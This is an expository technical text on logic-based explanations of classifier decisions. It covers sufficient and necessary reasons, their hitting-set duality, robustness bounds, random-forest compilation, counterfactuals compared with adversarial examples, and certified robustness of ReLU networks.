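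Writing out the sufficient reasons one at a time soon becomes hopeless. Imagine an application with 20 requirements, where either of two documents satisfies each requirement and the classifier approves anyone who satisfies all 20. An applicant who sends in all 40 documents has one sufficient reason for every way of picking one document per requirement, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Yet the complete reason fits on one line:

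(A₁ ∨ B₁) ∧ (A₂ ∨ B₂) ∧ … ∧ (A₂₀ ∨ B₂₀).

Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason for a decision diagram's decision in time linear in the diagram's size, however many sufficient reasons there are. They illustrate this with a small classifier that tests Z first, then X if Z is positive or Y if Z is negative, so its formula is (Z ∧ X) ∨ (¬Z ∧ Y). The instance is positive on all three features.

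1. At each test, add the case where both branches lead to "yes", so that the result of the test doesn't matter. The formula becomes (Z ∧ X) ∨ (¬Z ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Y).
2. Replace every value that the instance doesn't have with "false". This removes ¬Z ∧ Y and leaves (Z ∧ X) ∨ (X ∧ Y).

The sufficient reasons are therefore {X, Z} and {X, Y}. Without the first step we would have missed {X, Y}. Darwiche and Hirth point out that the original method of Shih, Choi and Darwiche for listing PI-explanations could miss it too, because it worked from a list of prime implicants that might be incomplete.

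Missing a sufficient reason can mislead someone who is checking a decision for discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or hometown, can reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. If some sufficient reason contains none, fixing the features in that reason preserves the decision however the protected features change. Conversely, if no change to the protected features can reverse the decision, then the unprotected features form a sufficient set, and we can shrink that set to a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

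In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the entrance exam, they are male, or they come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her sufficient reasons are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. A program that returned only the second would make an unbiased decision look biased. The second reason is still worth knowing because it proves that the classifier makes a biased decision about at least one applicant. For example, two women with good grades who failed the exam get different decisions if only one comes from a rich hometown.

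### Three pixels out of 256

Darwiche describes a convolutional neural network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels with 98.74 percent accuracy. For one image that it correctly classified as a 0, three white pixels form a sufficient reason. As long as those three stay white, the network classifies the image as a 0 for all 2²⁵³ settings of the other pixels.

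This is a very strong certificate, since nobody can reverse the decision without changing at least one of three particular pixels, but it is a disappointing explanation of why the image is a 0. A person would point to the closed loop, and three pixels don't make a loop. The same guarantee means the classifier also labels as 0 a completely white square, many images of static, and any drawing of a 1 in which those three pixels are white.

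The explanation is still correct, but it describes the network rather than digits, and it exposes a weakness in the network's other decisions. Turning the three pixels white in any image that the network classifies as a 1 must change the answer to "0". So no "1" from this network has a robustness above 3 pixels, however clear the handwriting. By the same argument, a sufficient reason with k features for one class of any classifier limits the robustness of every decision for another class to at most k. In the pregnancy example, {S} has one feature, and every "no" has robustness 1. A short sufficient reason therefore means that the decision it explains holds whatever the values of all but a few features, but also that changing those few features can overturn any decision for another class, and the accuracy figure reflects neither effect.

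Sufficient reasons are often much longer than this. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, computed them for random forests trained on 38 public datasets. The average length was 2.2 out of 9 features on a lending dataset and 35.9 out of 60 on a sonar dataset. A reason made up of 36 sonar readings guarantees the decision just as firmly as one made up of two features, but few people would learn much from it.

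### Features with more than two values

Fixing a feature at one exact value can make a guarantee narrower than necessary. The decision tree described earlier flags an overweight patient of 55 or older with blood type A as susceptible to a disease. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, call this patient Susan, the name Darwiche gave to patient 1. One sufficient reason for the decision, consisting of age and blood type, guarantees a "yes" for anyone aged 55 or older with blood type A, whatever their weight.

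But the tree also returns "yes" at that age for blood type B, whatever the weight. "Age at least 55 and blood type A or B" is a stronger guarantee because it covers six combinations of blood type and weight instead of three. Ji and Darwiche call it a general sufficient reason. Each feature in it has a set of allowed values that includes the instance's own. No set can be enlarged without losing the guarantee, and no other condition of this kind gives the guarantee using only some of the same features.

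The extra detail can separate classifiers that otherwise look alike. Ji and Darwiche give a second tree for which Susan's ordinary sufficient reasons are identical:

| | Sufficient reasons | General sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 55+ and type A; 55+ and overweight | 55+ and type A or B; 55+ and overweight |
| Second tree | 55+ and type A; 55+ and overweight | 55+ and type A or O; 55+ and overweight or normal weight |

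If a clerk might have recorded Susan's blood type wrongly, the right-hand column is the useful one.

Requiring as few features as possible discards some information. Darwiche's tutorial uses a similar tree and a diabetic, overweight patient with blood type A as an example. The condition "diabetic, not of normal weight, and not blood type O" guarantees the patient's "yes", and if it allowed any more values for a feature, the guarantee would no longer hold. The condition isn't a general sufficient reason, because it uses all three features when two are enough. But it covers an underweight diabetic with blood type AB, whom neither of the patient's general sufficient reasons covers.

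An explanation that fixes a numeric feature at an exact value is of little use. In an example from Izza and colleagues, an explanation fixes a patient's height at 1.825 metres, when a range from 1.75 to 1.84 metres would be more informative. Their inflated explanations start from a sufficient reason and widen each fixed value, one feature at a time, into the largest range that still guarantees the decision.

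A student's grade gives an example of a sufficient reason. The final score is the larger of the mark for a research project and a weighted average of the other marks (0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework). All marks run from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more earns an A, and a score from 7 up to 9 earns a B. The student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project, which makes a B. The quiz and project marks together are a sufficient reason for the B. Whatever the exam and homework marks, a 5 on the quiz keeps the weighted average from exceeding 1.5 + 6 + 1 = 8.5, and the project mark keeps the final score from falling below 8.

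The search next widens the range of the quiz mark. The mark can fall to 0, because the project alone secures the B. It can rise as long as 0.3 × quiz + 7 stays below 9, which allows marks up to about 6.67, but the search moves in steps of 0.2 and stops at 6.6. The project mark can then range from 7 to 8.8. So a quiz mark between 0 and 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8 guarantee a B, whatever the exam and homework marks are.

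Widening also certifies robustness. Every feature can now vary within a range, and the smallest margin is 0.8, between the student's project mark and the top of its range, so the decision is 0.8-robust in l-infinity distance. Its actual robustness is 1, because a project mark of 9 would earn an A. Widening in finer steps would close most of the gap.

The ranges can depend on the order in which the program widens them, so a narrow range may only mean that the program widened that feature last. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" when x + y is at most 10, both features run from 0 to 20, and the instance is (3, 3). Widening x first lets x rise to 7 but keeps y from rising above 3. Widening y first swaps these limits. Letting both rise to 5 would be just as valid.

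With random forests, the program can add whole intervals and needs no step size, because a forest compares each number with a finite list of thresholds. In the tests by Izza and colleagues, with 100 trees per forest, producing an inflated explanation averaged about 7 seconds across the datasets and 144 seconds on the slowest. On three datasets, no feature's range widened. This is unavoidable with yes-or-no features, because a feature that could take either value would not belong in a sufficient reason.

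### A stable decision with an unstable explanation

Even if a decision is proven to persist, its explanation may not. Suppose a program explains patient 1's "yes" by {B, U}, and a repeat urine test comes back negative. The decision is still "yes", but the blood and urine results no longer guarantee it, and the only sufficient reason left is {S}.

For yes-or-no features, changing one feature without changing the class always leaves the two inputs with a sufficient reason in common. The features on which they agree form a sufficient set, so some sufficient reason lies inside it. Changing two features can remove every common reason, even if the class stays the same. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that returns "yes" if Z is positive and X and Y have the same value. When all three features are positive, the only sufficient reason is all three values together. If X and Y are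 both flipped, the answer is still "yes", but the only sufficient reason is now that X and Y are negative and Z is positive.

When features are numeric, a tiny change to an input can change its sufficient reasons. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes a decision tree that first compares feature 2 with a threshold of 3. Two inputs that differ only in feature 2, with values 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, and the tree may use different features from then on. The paper uses this example to discuss feature scores, but it also works for sufficient reasons if we fill in the branches. Suppose that if feature 2 is below 3, the tree returns "yes" exactly when feature 1 is positive. From 3 up to 10, it returns "yes" exactly when feature 3 is positive, and from 10 upwards it always returns "no". If features 1 and 3 are positive in both inputs, both get a "yes", but the only sufficient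 reason is {1, 2} at 2.99 and {2, 3} at 3.01.

The decision itself is robust. If features 1 and 3 take the values 0 and 1, no change smaller than 1 in l-infinity distance reverses either "yes". A verifier could certify both inputs at ε = 0.5, but the explanation would still switch at 3. Widening the ranges doesn't remove the switch, because one explanation then covers values below 3 and the other covers values from 3 up to 10.

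If the tree lacked the "no" branch above 10, the two inputs would share the sufficient reason {1, 3}, and a program could give the same explanation for both. Some instability therefore comes from choosing among several sufficient reasons, and reporting the complete reason removes it. The rest comes from the classifier. Zhou and colleagues accept that slowly varying explanations are easier to understand but note that stability can conflict with correctness. When the tree switches from one feature to another, an unchanged explanation would be false.

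Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) make a more general claim in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They define a prediction certificate as accuracy, calibration or any other quantity that depends only on a model's predictions for sampled inputs and their labels. Their proof uses two models that differ in the weight on a single feature, which is zero on every input in the certification data. The two models therefore make identical predictions on those data and have identical prediction certificates, but their sensitivity maps, which measure how strongly the output responds to each feature, differ. In a demonstration, accuracy in deployment fell from 0.82 to 0.41 as the dormant feature became active.

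The theorem is sound for sampled predictions. Shakhovska and colleagues say it also covers certified adversarial robustness, which is too broad if the proof includes inputs where the dormant feature is active. To show that a set without that feature is sufficient, a solver must consider every value the feature could take. Where the feature can reverse the second model's decision, the proof fails and the feature must stay in the sufficient reason. The two models then have different sufficient reasons despite their identical test results. Two classifiers that agree on every possible input have the same sufficient reasons, because these depend only on the function κ. A certificate for small changes is less help, since the region it covers may contain no input where the dormant feature is active.

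## Necessary reasons and the fewest changes that reverse a decision

A sufficient reason guarantees a decision, but someone who wants a different decision needs to know which features to change. A set of features Y can reverse the decision on an instance v if

for some x in F: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A set of features Y can reverse a decision if changing only the features in Y can produce an input with another class. A necessary reason is a set that can reverse the decision but no longer can if we drop any feature from it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, called such a set a contrastive explanation because it answers "why this class and not another?" The name "necessary reason" comes from Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*.

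Patient 1 has the necessary reasons {S, B} and {S, U}, since a "no" requires a negative scan and a negative blood or urine result. Patient 2 has only {S}. A patient with three negative results has {S} and {B, U}, because a positive scan would change the decision to "yes", and so would positive blood and urine results together.

### A reversal has to touch every sufficient reason

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that sufficient and necessary reasons determine each other. Changing a set of features can reverse a decision exactly when the set contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

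1. Y can reverse the decision exactly when the rest is not a sufficient set. Both conditions mean that some input agrees with the instance on the rest and gets another class.
2. The rest is not sufficient exactly when it contains no sufficient reason. Every sufficient set can be cut down to a sufficient reason, and adding features to a sufficient reason keeps it sufficient.
3. The rest contains no sufficient reason exactly when every sufficient reason has a feature in Y.

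The necessary reasons are therefore the minimal sets that share an element with every sufficient reason, called the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. The same argument works with the roles exchanged, so the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the necessary reasons. The argument does not depend on which inputs count as possible, so it also holds if we allow only inputs within a stated distance of the instance.

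To reverse the decision for patient 1, we have to change at least one result in each of {S} and {B, U}, which means changing the scan and one of the other two tests. For patient 2, we only have to change the result in {S}. If a classifier gives every input the same class, the only sufficient reason is the empty set. No set can share an element with the empty set, so there are no necessary reasons. This is what we should expect, because no change to the input can reverse the decision.

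Darwiche and Ji give a larger example, an applicant called Luna whom a classifier admits to an academic program. Luna is a repeat applicant with a pass in the entrance exam, good grades, some work experience and a rich hometown. The reasons for the decision are:

| Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|
| exam, grades, hometown | hometown |
| exam, work experience, hometown | exam, grades |
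| exam, earlier application, hometown | exam, work experience |
| grades, work experience, hometown | grades, work experience, earlier application |

Every set on the left shares a feature with every set on the right. The hometown appears in all four sufficient reasons, so changing it alone gets Luna rejected.

Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some necessary reason. Patient 2's blood and urine results belong to no reason of either kind, so they don't help to guarantee the decision, and no minimal reversal includes them.

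The duality is older than explainable AI. Ignatiev and colleagues derive it from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) gives it the same origin. In Marques-Silva's sketch of the translation, each feature is a component that "works" if it keeps the instance's value. If we then observe a different class, some component must have failed. A minimal set of components that cannot all be working is a sufficient reason, and a minimal set of failures that would account for the observation is a necessary reason.

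### Robustness and the length of reasons

The robustness of a decision, measured as the fewest features that must change to reverse it, equals the number of features in its shortest necessary reason. If an input gets a different class from the instance, the features on which the two differ include a necessary reason, because changing them can reverse the decision. Conversely, for every necessary reason, some input differs from the instance on exactly those features and gets a different class.

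By the duality, robustness is also the size of the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every sufficient reason. This is why the two patients can share the sufficient reason {S} and still differ in robustness. Patient 1 has a second sufficient reason, {B, U}, which has no feature in common with {S}, so reversing the decision takes two changes. Patient 2 has no second reason, so changing S is enough.

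Two bounds follow, and they hold for yes-or-no features and for features with more values.

*Separate reasons.* If a decision has k sufficient reasons and no two of them share a feature, its robustness is at least k, because reversing the decision requires changing at least one feature in each reason. A list of k such reasons therefore certifies that any k − 1 changes cannot reverse the decision, even if there are other reasons that nobody has found.

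If a decision on n features has a finite robustness r, every set of n − r + 1 features is sufficient, because fixing that many leaves only r − 1 features free, too few to reverse the decision. A sufficient reason therefore has at most n − r + 1 features, since we could drop a feature from a longer one and the rest would still be sufficient.

We can test both bounds on four simple decisions. The "and" classifier returns "yes" only if all n features are 1. The parity classifier returns "yes" if the number of 1s is odd, so flipping any one feature changes the class. The majority classifier has five features and returns "yes" if at least three of them are 1.

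| Decision | Sufficient reasons | Most reasons with no shared feature | Robustness | Length bound, n − r + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And", all ones | all n features together | 1 | 1 | n |
| "And", all zeros | each feature alone | n | n | 1 |
| Parity, any input | all n features together | 1 | 1 | n |
| Majority of five, all ones | any three features | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first bound is exact in three rows but falls short for the majority vote. The majority vote has ten sufficient reasons of three features each, and any two of them overlap because there are only five features, so the bound guarantees a robustness of only 1. The length bound is exact in every row, but it can be loose in other cases. It allows patient 2 a sufficient reason with three features, but patient 2's only sufficient reason has one.

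A short sufficient reason does not make a decision robust. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 yes-or-no features and returns the value of the first. Each of its decisions has a sufficient reason with one feature, and changing that feature reverses the decision. The "and" classifier at all zeros also has sufficient reasons with one feature, but it has n of them, one for each feature, so reversing its decision takes n changes. Similarly, the three white pixels that guarantee a "0" for Darwiche's handwritten digit aren't enough to determine whether changing one pixel would reverse that decision, because that depends on the image's other sufficient reasons.

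High robustness limits how long a sufficient reason can be, but usually not by much. The most robust input of the first digit network that Shi and colleagues compiled has a robustness of 27 pixels out of 256, which guarantees only that that input's sufficient reasons have at most 230 pixels.

### Reading necessary reasons off a formula

We can write patient 1's complete reason in two equivalent ways:

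S ∨ (B ∧ U) = (S ∨ B) ∧ (S ∨ U).

The left side lists the sufficient reasons, joined by "or", and the right side lists the necessary reasons, joined by "and". Darwiche and Ji prove that this holds in general. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", and it is an implicate of a formula if every input that satisfies the formula also satisfies the clause. An implicate is prime if dropping any of its conditions would stop it from being an implicate. The necessary reasons for a decision are the prime implicates of its complete reason, and the sufficient reasons are the prime implicants.

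The numbers of sufficient and necessary reasons can differ greatly. The applicant with 40 documents, two for each of 20 requirements, has 1,048,576 sufficient reasons but only 20 necessary reasons, one for each pair of documents. Withdrawing both documents in any pair reverses the approval, so the robustness is 2.

Necessary reasons are often easier to compute as well. For a decision tree with yes-or-no features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to find all of them in polynomial time. For each leaf with the other class, the method lists the features whose values on the path to that leaf differ from the instance's. It then discards any list that contains another. The pregnancy tree has two "no" leaves. One path has a negative scan and a negative blood test, and the other has a negative scan, a positive blood test and a negative urine test. Patient 1 differs from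 these paths on {S, B} and {S, U}, and both lists are kept. Patient 2 differs on {S} and {S, B}, and the second is discarded because it contains the first. Darwiche and Ji find a similar contrast for a broad class of complete reasons. Their algorithm lists the shortest necessary reasons in time polynomial in the size of the formula and of the list, but finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard.

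The duality gives a way to attack that harder problem. Marques-Silva describes a loop that collects necessary reasons until they pin down a smallest sufficient reason:

1. Find a smallest set that meets every necessary reason found so far.
2. Ask a solver whether fixing that set guarantees the decision. If it does, stop.
3. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input with another class. Shrink the features on which that input differs from the instance to a new necessary reason, and repeat.

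For patient 1, the loop starts with the empty set, which does not guarantee the decision, and might first find the necessary reason {S, B}. It might then try {B}, which fails the check, and find a second necessary reason, {S, U}. The smallest set that shares a feature with both is {S}, which passes the check. No smaller set can be sufficient, because it too would have to share a feature with each necessary reason. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that this method is often faster than searching for a smallest explanation directly.

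### A minimum at each "and", a sum at each "or"

To find the robustness of a decision, we need only the length of the shortest necessary reason. The 2026 paper by Ji and Darwiche computes it in one pass over the complete reason, written as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The value of each part is the fewest features that must change to make that part false:

- A single feature value has the value 1.
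- The constant "true" has the value infinity, and "false" has the value 0.
- An "and" takes the minimum of its inputs' values, because making one input false is enough.
- An "or" takes the sum, because every input has to become false.

In patient 1's complete reason, S ∨ (B ∧ U), the "and" has the value min(1, 1) = 1 and the "or" has the value 1 + 1 = 2. Patient 2's complete reason, S, has the value 1. For the applicant with 40 documents, each pair has the value 2, so the minimum over the 20 pairs is also 2. The program can compute this without listing the million sufficient reasons.

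The sum is correct only if the inputs of an "or" share no features. Take the formula (S ∧ B) ∨ (S ∧ U). Each half has the value 1, so the rule gives 2, but changing S makes both halves false, so the right answer is 1. Ji and Darwiche therefore require a circuit in which the inputs of every "or" share no features. Rewriting the formula as S ∧ (B ∨ U) meets this requirement and gives min(1, 2) = 1.

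The same pass can record which sets of features achieve the minimum. An "and" gate keeps the sets from the input with the smaller value, or from both inputs if they tie. An "or" gate combines each set from one input with each set from the other. For patient 1, this returns {S, B} and {S, U}. If the program stores the value of each gate, computing the robustness takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

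### Features with more than two values

With yes-or-no features, a necessary reason also tells us what to do, since the only way to change a feature is to flip it. With more values, it names the features but not their new values. Susan, the overweight patient of 55 or older with blood type A, has the necessary reasons {age} and {weight, blood type}. The second allows six combinations of a new weight and a new blood type, and only three of them reverse the "yes":

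| New weight | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | yes | no | no |
| Underweight | yes | yes | no |

Ji and Darwiche (2023) introduced general necessary reasons to close this gap. A general necessary reason gives each of its features a set of allowed values, and moving all of those features outside their sets always reverses the decision. Susan has two for weight and blood type. The first is "overweight, or type A, B or AB", which we can violate by making Susan type O and either underweight or normal weight. The second is "overweight or underweight, or type A or B", which we can violate by making her normal weight and type AB or O. Together, these violations cover exactly the three "no" cells in the table.

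Ordinary necessary reasons are enough for computing robustness, because at least one way of changing the features in each reason reverses the decision, but they are not enough for listing every shortest reversal. In an example from the 2026 paper, two features can each be 1, 2 or 3, the instance has value 1 for both, and the classifier keeps the class as long as either feature is 1 or 2. The necessary reason contains both features, so the robustness is 2. Of the four ways to change both, only setting both to 3 reverses the decision. The general necessary reason, "the first is 1 or 2, or the second is 1 or 2", identifies this change because it is violated only when both features are 3.

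Ji and Darwiche find all the shortest reversals in two stages. They first run the robustness computation to find the smallest sets of features. They then derive only the clauses on those features from the general reason, a version of the complete reason that allows sets of values. They can safely discard the longer clauses early because combining clauses never produces a shorter one.

When there are more than two classes, reversing a decision may lead to a class other than the desired one. Darwiche gives the example of an applicant who is approved for a small loan but wants a large one. A change based on a necessary reason for the "small loan" decision might lead to a rejection. Merging "small loan" and "declined" into one class and computing the necessary reasons for the merged decision avoids this, because any change that reverses that decision leads to a large loan.

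### Compiling a random forest

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class, and the class with the most votes wins. To apply these methods to a forest, Ji and Darwiche must first turn the vote into a formula. They use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each take two values and put the larger one first. For true-or-false votes, the larger value is their "or" and the smaller is their "and", so the network needs only these two kinds of gate.

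Three trees with votes a, b and c need three comparators. The first turns a and b into a ∨ b and a ∧ b. The second compares a ∧ b with c and passes on the larger, (a ∧ b) ∨ c. The third compares that with a ∨ b, and the smaller of the two is the second-largest vote:

(a ∨ b) ∧ ((a ∧ b) ∨ c).

This formula is true exactly when at least two trees vote "yes". Replacing a, b and c with the trees' formulas gives a formula for the whole forest in terms of the original features.

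With three or more classes, counting the votes for one class is not enough to tell whether it wins. A class with four votes out of ten wins if the other two get three each, but loses if they get one and five. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare classes in pairs. With n trees, class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when the number of trees that vote for i plus the number that don't vote for j is at least n. A sorting network can check this sum too, and class i wins or ties if it passes the check against every other class.

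These circuits are small and quick to build. On 19 public datasets with 4 to 34 features, building them for all the classes of a forest of 15 to 100 trees took at most 7.1 seconds. With 1,000 trees per forest, the slowest build took 324 seconds. But different trees test the same features, so the inputs of an "or" often overlap, and the robustness computation would give wrong answers on them.

The second stage rewrites the circuits as decision graphs in which no path repeats a test whose outcome is already settled. The complete reason then takes only linear time to compute and has the separation that the sum requires. This stage is the bottleneck. Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on its running time, and they used smaller forests on some datasets, down to 9 trees. Twelve of the 19 forests had at least 50 trees. A selection of the results shows how uneven the cost is:

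| Dataset | Features | Trees | Compilation per class | Average robustness | Average number of sufficient / necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 3.9 s | 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 100 | 0.5 s | 1.90 | 4.0 / 3.6 |
| appendicitis | 7 | 100 | 2,056 s | 1.88 | 6.4 / 8.7 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,228 s | 1.25 | 3.5 / 3.6 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 3,155 s | 1.41 | 40.3 / 45.0 |
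| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 s | 1.73 | 761.0 / 777.9 |

A forest needs compiling only once, and after that each decision is usually quick to explain. Listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision took less than a tenth of a second on average for 13 of the datasets. The ionosphere data took longest, at 77 seconds for the sufficient reasons and 2.9 seconds for the necessary ones. On 17 datasets, an average of fewer than ten general necessary reasons was enough to describe every shortest reversal of a decision.

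The average robustness was below 2 on every dataset. On three of them it was 1.00 over at most 100 test inputs, which means that changing a single feature could reverse every decision tested. However, this measure counts how many features change and lets each one change by any amount. If reversing the classification of an iris requires moving its petal width from one end of the scale to the other, the classification is not fragile. Its robustness also cannot exceed 4, because the flower is described by only four measurements. The results do show that a vote among 100 trees does not make a decision depend on many features at once. They cover only forests that could be compiled, with trees at most four tests deep. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solver-based methods handle larger forests, though those methods usually compute one explanation at a time.

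### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have led to another outcome, for example "if your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." Formally, it is an input x that solves

minimise d(v, x) subject to κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

sometimes with a particular class as the target. Researchers who attack classifiers solve the same problem. If the closest reversing input lies at distance r, it is an adversarial example for every distance limit of at least r, and r is the robustness of the decision. When d counts features, the features that change form a shortest necessary reason.

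Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and they bound the distance between the solutions. Yet a counterfactual seems to explain a decision, while an adversarial example seems to expose a defect in the classifier.

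Wachter and colleagues suggested two differences between attacks and explanations. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many features, whereas a good explanation changes few, and attacks produce images that would not occur in the real world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier, but nobody finds that explanatory. Adversarial images have also kept working after being printed and photographed, and people do manipulate images on purpose. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the features mean. The mathematics is the same whether the feature is a loan applicant's income or the redness of one pixel, but only the income means something to people.

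Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that attacks exist for meaningful features too. A loan applicant might discover that claiming two more pets gets the loan approved. In Freiesleben's account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier is always right about handwritten digits, the closest image to a given 3 that it classifies as a 9 is a real 9. That image is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because it is classified correctly.

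Freiesleben adds a smaller difference: a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Suppose an applicant is told that a higher income and a different gender would have brought approval, when a higher income alone would have been enough. Including the unnecessary change makes gender look like a cause, but it would not matter to an attacker.

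The argument from the perfect classifier is convincing if "adversarial" implies an error. It is weaker for decisions such as loans, where, as Browne and Swift observe, the classifier's output settles the outcome and there may be no independent right answer. The formal identity also still holds for anyone who asks only whether a decision persists, since that question doesn't involve the true label.

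The true label matters when we judge whether low robustness is a fault. Patient 2's "yes" has robustness 1 because it rests on one positive scan. If that scan were negative too, "no" would probably be correct, and a classifier that still returned "yes" would be more robust but less useful. The decision on an image of a clear digit 1 also has robustness 1 if changing one pixel makes the classifier return "2", but that "2" is a mistake.

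## Proofs that no small change reverses a neural network's decision

Sufficient and necessary reasons let each free feature take any value in its domain, but camera noise changes every pixel of an image only slightly. For neural networks with real-valued inputs, researchers therefore usually ask whether a decision is ε-robust in l-infinity distance, where every feature may change by up to ε at the same time.

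### The margin between classes

The margin of a class at an input is its score minus the highest score of any other class. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, write the robustness of a decision for class c as a condition on the margin:

min over i ≠ c of ( f_c(x) − f_i(x) ) > 0 for every x in the region,

where f_i(x) is the score of class i. To prove robustness, a verifier has to show that the lowest margin in the region is above zero. It doesn't need the exact minimum. Any number that is provably no higher than the minimum will do, as long as that number is positive.

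If the scores were linear, this would be as easy as for the linear classifier with weights (3, 4). Neural networks are nonlinear because they apply an activation function between layers. The most common one is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU to the total. A neuron is active when this total is positive and inactive when it is negative. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network is a linear function of its input.

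A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the difficulty. It gives class A the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5 and class B the score ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the margin of class A is

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5.

At the instance (1, 1), the margin is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the decision is A. Suppose we want to know whether this decision is ε-robust for ε = 1, meaning it stays A for all inputs with both features between 0 and 2.

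### Three methods on one network

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 4, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2. After ReLU, the first neuron lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2. Taking the lowest value of the first and the highest value of the second gives a margin of at least 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5. This lower bound is valid, but because it is negative, it does not prove that the decision stays the same.

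The bound is pessimistic because no input produces both extremes. The first neuron is 0 only at (0, 0), and the second is 2 only at (2, 0), where the first is also 2. Interval bounds do not reflect that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

A linear relaxation keeps this dependence by replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it. The first neuron needs no replacement, since x₁ + x₂ is never negative here and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second does, because ReLU bends at 0, in the middle of its range. The margin subtracts this neuron, so a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on the neuron. The best line above the bend joins the two ends of the range, which gives ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1 for z between −2 and 2. Substituting it yields

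m(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) + 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The right side is lowest at (0, 0), where it equals −0.5. That is closer, but it is neither a proof nor a refutation, because the network's actual margin there is +0.5 and the class is still A. The error of 1 is the gap between the line and ReLU at z = 0.

We can remove the gap by treating the two sides of the bend separately:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
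- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 0, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the decision is robust at ε = 1. The bound of 0.5 is exact, since the network reaches it at (0, 0).

The same calculations for smaller regions around (1, 1) give these lower bounds on the margin:

| ε | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Splitting (exact) |
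|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The robustness of the decision is 1.25. Interval bounds can certify any ε below 0.625, half of that, and the linear relaxation can certify any ε below about 0.83, two thirds of it. So methods that need less computation are often good enough if we only want to certify an ε smaller than the robustness.

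### Where incomplete methods lose precision

Interval bounds and linear relaxations are sound but incomplete. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, trace most of the lost precision to what they call unstable neurons. A neuron is unstable over a region if its sum can be either negative or positive there, and stable otherwise. In the example, the first neuron is stable and the second unstable. ReLU on a stable neuron is either the identity or the constant zero, so no precision is lost. Each unstable neuron adds an error, which widens the ranges in the next layer and makes more neurons there unstable. In a deep network, the final bounds may be useless even if every approximation was reasonable.

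A linear relaxation for a deep network usually works backwards. The program starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, then replaces each ReLU in that layer with a line to get a weighted sum of the layer before. It repeats this until only the input features are left, then minimises that sum over a box, which takes one line of arithmetic. This method is called CROWN.

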